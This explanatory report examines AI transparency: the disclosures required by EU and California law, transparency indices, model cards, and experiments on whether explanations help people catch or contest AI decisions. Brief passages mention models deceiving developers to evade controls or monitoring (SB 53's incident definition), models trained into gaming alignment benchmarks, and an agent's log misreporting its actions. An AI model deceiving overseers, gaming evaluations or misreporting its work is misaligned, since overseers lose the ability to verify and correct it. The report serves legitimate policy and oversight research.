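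> We refused your claim on 12 March. An AI system drafted the decision and a claims handler approved it. The system used your claim form, your plumber's report, your policy and your two earlier claims. Our letter cited clause 14, which excludes gradual leaks. But the main reason was a high risk score, which came largely from your earlier claims. When we reran the claim without them, the system usually proposed payment. You can correct any of these facts, send new evidence, and ask a different handler to decide the claim again.

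The insurer needs to know how the product behaves across many claims. Its disclosure comes from the agent's supplier, ideally before the insurer signs the contract:

> Version 4.2 drafts decisions on household claims under €10,000 for a person to review. In tests on 3,000 past claims, its drafts matched senior handlers' decisions 91% of the time, but 78% of the time when the cause of damage was disputed. Drafts follow the risk score closely when it exceeds 0.7. We have not tested scores built for other kinds of policy. Handlers should read the plumber's report before they open the draft. Logging of retrieved passages is off by default. We give 30 days' notice before changing the language model.

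The regulator needs enough evidence to check the insurer's account and to see whether other claimants have the same problem:

> We attach the full log, the versions and fingerprints of each component, and the insurer's 3 February edit to the agent's instructions. All 20 reruns on the original versions produced refusals. Without the earlier claims, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.42 and 18 of 20 drafts proposed payment. Without clause 14, 19 of 20 drafts still proposed refusal but cited another clause. The handler opened the draft at 10:14:05 and approved it at 10:14:09. Refusals rose from 11% to 19% of claims after the February edit. We also enclose the minutes approving the agent's use and, in confidence, the scoring formula.

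The claimant's version omits the formula, which would be little help to most people. It also omits the four seconds between opening and approval. That might be the most useful fact for an appeal, because it bears on whether a human really took part and therefore on whether the GDPR right applies, but an insurer has no obvious incentive to volunteer it. The insurer's version contains nothing about this claimant, but a careful buyer who read it would have noticed that the agent depends on the score and switched on the missing logs. None of the three versions explains why the language model follows the score so closely. The supplier may not know, and the model's developer has no part in any of them.

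### The general public

Members of the public mostly decide whether to use or trust a system, and what to ask of their politicians. Authors and publishers also want to know whether a developer trained on their work. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using a Commission template. The template covers broad types of sources, such as public datasets, licensed data and scraped websites. Developers must list the most heavily scraped domains but not individual works, so a newspaper may find its website in the summary, but a novelist will probably not find a book. The California Legislature's *SB 53* notes that state law already imposed a similar duty, requiring developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data by January 2026.

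The public also has a right to know when it is dealing with AI. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people to make this clear from the start, unless it is obvious. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. The maximum fine is the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

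This notice tells people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not how it works. It also does not cover the insurance refusal, because the duty applies only when the AI communicates with the person directly, not when it operates in the background or through a human intermediary. If the claimant had discussed the leak with the insurer's chatbot, the chatbot would have had to identify itself as an AI. A letter drafted by an AI and sent by a clerk appears to need no notice.

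Investors are a more specialised public audience, since they decide where to put money. In 2026 Partnership on AI published draft recommendations to help companies identify what to disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Wallace, who works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope, who consults for it, explain that the test for including information is whether it is "material", meaning that omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the report's main readers. They think companies write too much about the programmes they run and should concentrate on where the real risks are, what the overall strategy is, and who in management and on the board is responsible. They also want companies to cover the same topics with the same methods every year, on a predictable schedule, as they do in financial reporting.

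An annual report along these lines could name the director responsible for the insurer's use of AI, which none of the other public disclosures would do, but it would not help anyone reconstruct the refusal. The recommendations are a voluntary draft, still open for comment in September 2026, so nobody yet knows whether companies will follow them.

### What California publishes and what it keeps

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose some information to the public and some to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, smaller developers must produce a less stringent transparency report and don't need to produce a framework. The contents below come from Brookings' *What is California's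 AI safety law* and the statute.

| Disclosure | Who gets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed yearly | Public | Standards followed, use of outside assessors, internal governance, security of unreleased weights, response to incidents |
| Transparency report, before releasing or modifying a frontier model | Public | Capabilities, languages, intended uses, restrictions, results of catastrophic-risk assessments |
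| Summary of risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Assessments of catastrophic risk from models the developer uses itself |
| Incident report | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents |

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The public can't obtain incident reports through a records request, though the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027.

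SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual harm. The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights, where this leads to death or injury. The second is a developer losing control of a model, with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

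Legislators narrowed certain categories in the bill to incidents that result in harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. A developer therefore may not have to tell the state if thieves copy a model's weights or an agent breaks into another company's computers. A wrongly refused insurance claim falls far below the threshold for reporting.

New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. New York's, the RAISE Act, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

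All three draw on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Critics think California has enacted less verification than trust. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic way to check them, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

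In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making the approach work. The guide calls the law a critical first step and defends its basic bargain, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them while government checks it. It recommends that California build up the organisations able to evaluate models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also points to choices the state still has to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The first recommendation comes close to accepting the critics' point, since verification requires someone capable of doing it. Some of the guide's contributors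 have since taken jobs at Anthropic and at the state office that receives the reports, which gives them useful knowledge of both sides but also an interest in the arrangement.

Their last recommendation resembles a proposal made in Washington. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

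### Researchers, and the case for publishing the evidence

Outside researchers decide which risks to study, which methods to trust and which company claims to test. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a separate disclosure for them, so without special access they see only what the public sees. Cotra (2026) finds this inadequate in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Even researchers at AI companies search rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical lessons on training and monitoring, but the documents rarely contain enough detail to be much use.

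Cotra works on investigations at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but writes in a personal capacity. The essay mainly criticizes the growing enthusiasm for "verifying" what companies say about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Cotra thinks most of these claims are too vague to verify or disprove. The essay calls for much more evidence, in much more detail, and argues that whoever produces it should publish as much of it as possible.

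Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the details. Companies could learn from one another's methods and try them on their own models, whereas sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Independent scientists, who stand to gain much less from fast development than employees do, could join the argument over safety standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator was careless or too friendly to the company that gave it access, which is hard to tell from a verdict alone.

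Trade secrets are the most familiar objection to disclosure. A detailed account of how a company trains its models is worth money to competitors, and Cotra concedes that reports will need redactions. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Security is another objection, because a precise description of how a safeguard failed may help the next attacker.

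Once a test is public, developers can train models to pass it, deliberately or not. Cotra similarly worries that good results on existing alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the models to game them. An insurer faces the same problem on a smaller scale if it publishes the score at which the agent starts refusing claims, because fraudsters will aim just below it.

Another argument for confidentiality, which doesn't depend on any particular secret, is that a company may show an evaluator more if it knows the evaluator won't publish it. If everything had to be published, the evaluator might see less, and the public might get a fuller account of a less thorough investigation. Cotra replies, partly on practical grounds, that a private programme for sharing evidence between companies has been tried and proved very difficult. This doesn't fully answer the argument about evaluators,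 because they don't compete with the companies.

The balance seems to depend on the decision. A confidential verdict is of little use for setting an industry's safety standards, because the people who have to agree on the standards can't examine the reasoning. Cotra's argument is strong here, and the objections mostly support redacting or delaying particular details. For example, a developer can hold back test questions while the test is in use and publish them afterward. Confidential inspection can work well for a single refused claim, because the claimant needs a correct account and a fair decision, and a regulator can check the scoring formula without publishing it.

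SB 53 and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* differ on who decides what counts as a secret. Under SB 53, the developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must show the material to an authority or court, which decides. The second arrangement is slower and needs officials who can understand the material, but it gives the public a better reason to believe that the redactions are necessary.

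## Counts of what developers actually publish

Templates and laws describe what developers should write down. Several research groups have measured what developers actually publish by drawing up checklists and scoring public documents against them. The scores differ widely between companies, but most developers reveal little about their training data or how people use their models.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

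The most thorough of these counts is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three times since 2023. A foundation model is much the same as what EU law calls a general-purpose model. The Index gives each company a mark out of 100, with one point for each yes-or-no question, or "indicator", about its flagship model. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards.

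Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Two researchers score every company on every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then send the results to the companies, which can object or add information. In 2025 these replies raised scores by almost ten points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs.

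A company may earn no points for a general answer. OpenAI's system card for its o3 model states that the training data included public internet data and data from partners, users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the Index's published score sheet for the company, gives this statement 0 for how OpenAI acquires its data. A company can also earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. For example, if it rented the computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can say so and name the supplier that does know.

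The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest mark in the Index's history. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% on usage data, 26% on computing power and 29% on who uses the models and for what. They scored much higher, 69%, on both release practices and acceptable-use policies, which are matters that customers or lawyers need settled.

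Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data and competition discourages them from discussing computing power. But IBM earned all 34 points for resources while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so the researchers conclude that much depends on each company's choice. That seems right, although the choice may have been easier for IBM. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, and a company that spends far more has more to lose by describing how it built the model.

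A company's customers probably also affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged more than twice the score of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business buyer, such as the insurer in the water-damage case, takes on some of the model's risk and has reason to ask questions before signing.

Some companies explain why they withhold information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its omissions, arguing, for example, that details of training data could help someone poison that data and that figures on computing power could help competitors reverse-engineer its approach.

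### Whether transparency really fell in 2025

The scores of 58 and 41 come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from older ones, often making them stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. Now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

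The researchers also twice changed how they collected information. In 2023 they searched for public documents themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the improvement from 37 to 58 therefore came from these requests. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

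Wan and colleagues wrote reports for six important companies that had not submitted any. Those six scored about half as much as the companies that wrote their own. This could mean that outsiders can't find everything, or that secretive companies are less likely to take part. Wan and colleagues then compared the two groups on six indicators that anyone can check from outside, such as whether the weights are public. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally smaller than the one in overall scores, so both explanations are probably partly true.

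These changes are hard to separate in Mistral's case. Its score fell from 55 to 18, but it wrote its own report in 2024 and not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a model with public weights to one without. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to attribute to such changes, because Meta wrote its own report both times. It published a technical report for Llama 2, which included the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent, but released no such report for Llama 4.

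Some companies clearly disclosed less than before on the same subject. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Rankings also help in comparing years, because a stricter test affects every company. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. IBM and Writer raised their scores despite the harder test. It's reasonable to conclude that several leading developers became less open, but not that the industry became 17 points less open. A 2026 edition using the 2025 indicators would allow a much better comparison, but none seems to have appeared yet.

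### The indicators that matter for tracing a decision

Many of the 100 indicators, such as water consumption during training, have little to do with tracing. The table lists the ones that might help someone investigate a refused claim, with the number of companies that satisfied each in 2025. The last column refers to the five questions about the refusal.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 | Question it bears on |
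|---|---|---|
| A change log for the model | 13 | 1. Versions |
| How it numbers and retires versions | 7 at most | 1. Versions |
| Other models that this one derives from | 7 | 1. Versions |
| The model's weights | 5 | 3. Computation |
| The stages and aims of training | About half | 4. Training |
| The size of the training data | 5 | 4. Training |
| The sources of licensed data | 1 | 4. Training |
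| How it organises the staff who build and deploy the model | 3 | 5. Approval |
| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 | None directly |

Developers do best at disclosing versions, but a change log may not show which version handled a claim if the developer doesn't explain its version numbering. In 2024 Amazon described its version numbers and promised to notify customers of new versions and give them time to switch. But in 2025 it said that it did not publish a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, although its cloud service assigns each model a "lifecycle stage".

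Two of the Index's indicators relate to question 2, about inputs and instructions. One is whether the company publishes the default system prompt for at least one product, and the other is whether users can see the text a model generates as it reasons. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned every point in the group that includes these two indicators. A default prompt gives some idea of how the developer steers its own product, but the insurance agent runs on instructions that its supplier and the insurer wrote.

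The data indicators bear most directly on question 4, and this is where developers' documents give the least information. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, even though newspapers have reported many licensing deals between AI developers and publishers. Making weights downloadable doesn't solve this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An investigator could run such a model and study its internals, but would still have to guess which training documents led it to read exclusions broadly. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code together, so full disclosure is possible.

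No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic went further than most by publishing an analysis of a million conversations. IBM and Writer pointed out that their customers hold much of this information. In a 2026 review, Partnership on AI similarly judged that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing usage information and the rest had made limited progress. The public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

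None of the 100 indicators covers whether a developer's products keep logs of individual decisions or whether customers can get them. This gap is surprising to anyone interested in tracing, but understandable, since the Index measures what companies tell the public and logs are normally private. An indicator could still cover whether a company publishes the list of events that its product records. An insurer choosing between two AI agents would find that information more useful than most of what the Index covers.

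Published test results are also hard to check. Twelve of the thirteen companies published results on what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Four companies tested for risks before releasing their models and published the results at launch. If the insurer chose the agent based on a published score for reading long documents, it probably had no way to check whether the answers were in the model's training data.

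### Model cards and agents

Researchers had found similar gaps in ordinary model cards before the 2025 Index. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually filled in the training section, and filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

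The same researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Weekly downloads tended to rise afterward, though the association was moderate. This gives developers a selfish reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that anyone read them closely or chose a more suitable model as a result, because people may trust a page that looks complete.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the documentation for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. The paper also describes a system in which several language models collect a developer's public documents and agree on a score for completeness. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Developers lost the most points for missing information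 about deceptive behaviour, followed by hallucinations (confident false statements) and child safety.

xAI ranks near the top of this list but joint last in the Index, probably mainly because the two checklists weight topics differently. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while about a third of the Index score covers data, computing power and other resources, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing. The two projects may also have scored different versions of its model. A company's rank therefore depends a good deal on which omissions the researchers weight most heavily.

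Automatic scoring makes the Atlas cheap to produce, but it can introduce errors. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on the six companies whose reports they had to write. On average, it found extra information for 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found for eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to remove. The broad pattern in the Atlas is therefore more reliable than any single score.

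Both projects mainly score models, but a model's documents leave out much of what an agent does. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, covers these products separately. Its lead author, Leon Staufer, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that behaviour critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. The researchers found no public information for 198 (15%) of the 1,350 fields they tried to fill in. The gaps cluster in the fields on safety and on how agents interact with their surroundings. Only four agents had a system card of their own. Thirteen have what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those.

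For the insurance case, this means that the language model might have a system card 200 pages long while the claims agent has none.

### Disclosures that the law requires

Most of the disclosures counted so far were voluntary. New York City requires some by law, but a search there found few. The city's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

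The law applies only when a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a posted audit may therefore be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. The students couldn't tell which, and the researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

Official checks can miss problems too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies' websites against the same law and found at least 17 possible cases, largely because they looked more carefully.

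A more recent count covers the public training-data summaries under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, looked for them in August 2026, just after enforcement began, and found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It believes another 20 should exist, not counting older models that have until 2027 to publish theirs. It graded most summaries C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

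One complaint behind those grades is that many developers name Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without identifying the edition they used. Its contents change between editions, so nobody can work out which pages the model was trained on. Another is that AIAL found no developer that listed the most heavily scraped websites, which the official template calls for. Some companies also write that they "may" filter out illegal content, without stating whether they did. Google issued a single summary for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones that often revealed important differences between related models.

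AIAL's count of missing summaries depends partly on its reading of the law. For example, OpenAI published a summary for its GPT-5.6 Luna model but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL acknowledges this could be legal if Sol is only a modified version of Luna, but it plans to treat such models as separate in future. AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer.

The law does seem to have had some effect. Mistral earned none of the Index's 34 points for data and other resources in 2025, but a year later it had published several summaries of its training data, which voluntary scoring had not led it to do. AIAL found that at least some of these documents still lacked the name of Mistral's web crawler, which website owners need to block it.

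### What a score leaves out

A checklist records what a company says without verifying it. Wan and colleagues relied on official company communications to keep rumours and press reports from affecting the scores. A company that described its data sources falsely but in enough detail could therefore earn the same points as an honest one, and only someone with access to the training data could tell them apart.

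Part of IBM's score of 95 may also reflect how well it understood the test, because its replies closely followed the format of the sample answers the researchers had supplied. There is nothing wrong with this, since the samples were there to help. The researchers disclose that their Stanford institute has partnerships with IBM and Google, and state that these did not affect the scoring.

Published documents can still be hard to find. AIAL found some of the EU summaries almost by accident, on pages well away from the model's other documents. A claimant with an appeal deadline is unlikely to search as patiently as a research group. Under a yes-or-no score, a document that takes an afternoon to find can count the same as one linked from the product's front page.

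Closer reading can pick up some of what a count misses. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The stated aim of its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* was to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not to evaluate the models. This is a more demanding test than checking whether a section exists, but it still covers only the documents.

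A high score also doesn't mean that someone could trace a decision. If the claims agent ran on IBM's model rather than xAI's, an investigator would know far more about the training data and could better guess why the model reads exclusions broadly. But even if the developer scored 100, the claimant might still be unable to trace the decision because the insurer had left its logging off.

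## Experiments with people who read the documents

A complete document is of little use if it doesn't help its readers judge the system. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people a document or an explanation and observing what they do with it. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of tools for responsible AI, notes that earlier work had not checked whether anyone had tested the tools for usability or effectiveness. Download figures, like those in *What's documented in AI?*, measure only use, so they can't show whether readers judge the system better.

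The experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Understanding is a reader's ability to describe how the system works or predict its output. Trust is the reader's willingness to depend on the system. Correct reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ability to contest means that a person affected by a decision can find grounds for challenging it and get someone to consider those grounds. In the water-damage case, the clerk mainly needs correct reliance and the claimant mainly needs the ability to contest. A document could improve understanding or trust without helping the clerk or the claimant.

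### Choosing a system

Model cards are supposed to help people pick a suitable model. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two similar models for jobs such as subtitling broadcasts. Participants first chose from short descriptions, then read about the models' risks and could change their choice. They did this twice, once with the risk sections of ordinary model cards and once with richer reports. The researchers' own software wrote the richer reports, which matched risks to uses and suggested remedies. After reading them, developers and designers gave significantly better reasons for their choices. Media professionals also gave better reasons, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

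The score for "better reasons" partly counted the risks and remedies that people mentioned, and the richer reports gave them more to repeat. The researchers had also paired models so that neither was the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone chose more wisely. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about the risks in either format. That may be a healthy reaction, since they had made their first choice from a promotional description.

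Shorter documents seem to help too. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment by several of the same researchers. They gave 235 people either a full report on an AI system's likely effects or a short card, and asked them to write an email for or against adopting the system. Developers, compliance experts and members of the public all finished faster and wrote better emails with the card. The paper also cites an earlier test in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short version.

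Unlike the previous two experiments, *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured correct reliance. Its 330 online participants made 30 yes-or-no judgments about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each judgment, they could decide alone or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems, some of them bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the bad systems had a good label. When three or six of the ten systems were bad, the label helped participants get roughly one more answer right in every ten. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

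The label didn't make people use AI more often, but it helped them pick better systems. A separate group of 30 people saw a second label, for data quality, which let them identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They still handed over only 58% of the questions to AI, although earlier studies suggest that people answer just 50–60% of them correctly on their own. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

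Even an incomplete label helped, which could give the insurer choosing a claims agent some encouragement. But the bad systems in the experiment were right only about 15% of the time, far worse than tossing a coin. Real products rarely differ so much, so labels would probably help less in choosing between them.

### Catching its mistakes

People who use a system might catch more of its errors if they could see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple pricing model. Some saw the model's formula, including the weight it gave to each fact about an apartment, while others saw only its predicted price. The formula used two facts for some participants and eight for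 others. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

People who saw the two-fact formula understood the model better and were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model's large mistakes, as when it priced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms much too high.

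Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layouts. When they added a note pointing these out, the gap essentially disappeared. In another of the experiments, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in earlier experiments, though a comparison between separate experiments is weaker evidence. Still, it supports having the insurer's clerk read the plumber's report and form a view before opening the AI's draft, which takes little effort.

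Later work has tested the traces that AI agents produce, which list the steps an agent took and its comments on them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, on an agent that browses the web. In the first, employees of a large technology company used the agent to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer, although participants could read every step. On another task, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser showed two.

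The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than with the old display. A designer who asked users only how confident they felt would therefore have judged the new display a success. The study had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, and better displays may still help.

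Speed can mislead in the same way. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about an agent's steps 38% faster with a new display, taking 90 seconds per question instead of 145. Faster lookup helps an investigator who already knows what to look for, but it doesn't show that a clerk would notice something wrong.

Participants in the web-browsing studies who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online participants read one chain of thought in which a model judged whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. In some versions, the researchers planted a contradiction, an invented detail or an omission. About 69% of readers noticed the contradictions and 66% the invented details, but only 39% noticed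 that a key step was missing. Since 16% of those who read sound reasoning also reported an error, some of the 39% were probably guessing.

Readers trusted the model more when they agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82), and those who trusted it more were less likely to have spotted an error. Confident wording also made errors harder to notice. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so people may be better at spotting errors in reasoning about insurance policies. The result for omissions is still worrying for the clerk, because a chain of thought can read well without ever mentioning the plumber's report. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models. A separate problem is whether the reasoning a clerk reads accurately describes how the model reached its decision.

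### Challenging its decisions

The largest of these experiments on people in the claimant's position comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, randomly gave 8,860 UK adults one of four explanations of credit decisions. Participants imagined themselves as five applicants in turn and either accepted or challenged each decision. Two decisions were correct and three were mistaken refusals. One refusal was based on a false debt record, another relied on a single debt record despite an income of £180,000, and the third ignored relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

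The simplest explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. A second showed only the factors the algorithm used, how much each mattered and in which direction. A third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives percentages for the simplest explanation. For the other three, it gives the difference from those percentages, in percentage points.

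| Outcome | Data list | Factors | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
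| All five judgments | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked helped a little when the data was wrong but did considerable harm when the logic was wrong. People who saw the data list accepted the correct refusal about as often as everyone else, so they weren't simply more suspicious. The fuller explanations did improve one kind of understanding, raising the share of people who could name the most important factor by 16 to 18 percentage points. They also made people more confident that they could challenge a decision, even though they made them worse at doing so.

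Belton and colleagues hypothesise that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. The sharp drop after the exact rule was added fits this hypothesis well. If they are right, the legal right to an explanation may discourage people from questioning the rule, because it centres on the procedure a company actually applied. A refusal letter might work better if it also named relevant facts that the system had ignored, although the experiment didn't test this.

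The study has other limits, several of which its researchers point out. Every group received some explanation, so the results can't show whether an explanation is better than none. The algorithm was a simple decision tree, which is far easier to describe than a claims agent. Participants also earned money for right answers and knew the algorithm could make errors, whereas a real applicant has more at stake but may not suspect a mistake.

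Pressing a "challenge" button is also only the start of contesting a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting from recourse, in which people accept a decision as correct and want to know how to get a different one. Recourse may help a borrower who can pay off a debt, but the water-damage claimant can't prevent a leak that has already happened and needs grounds for saying the refusal was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that when a human makes the final decision, the person contesting it must also understand how that human used the machine's recommendation.

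Someone with a good argument against a decision still needs evidence and a forum to hear the challenge. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists "explanation without evidence" among five ways that challenges fail. It treats access to evidence, a forum, clear standards and effective remedies as no less necessary than an explanation. None of the experiments followed anyone through a real appeal, so at best they measured the first step of a challenge.

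### Specialists who read on behalf of others

One reply to these mixed results is that ordinary readers were never the main audience. Worth and colleagues note that datasheets typically address people who build AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies, but a lawyer or consumer group seems more likely to use it for them. The Aspen Institute's *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (2024) proposes rewriting cards so that policymakers know enough to ask follow-up questions.

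This arrangement works in other fields. Erlei and colleagues cite research on restaurants, where displaying hygiene grades improved kitchen hygiene and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. Diners don't need to understand food safety, because an inspector has assessed the kitchen. Public report cards in healthcare also changed what providers did, but gave some of them a reason to avoid high-risk patients.

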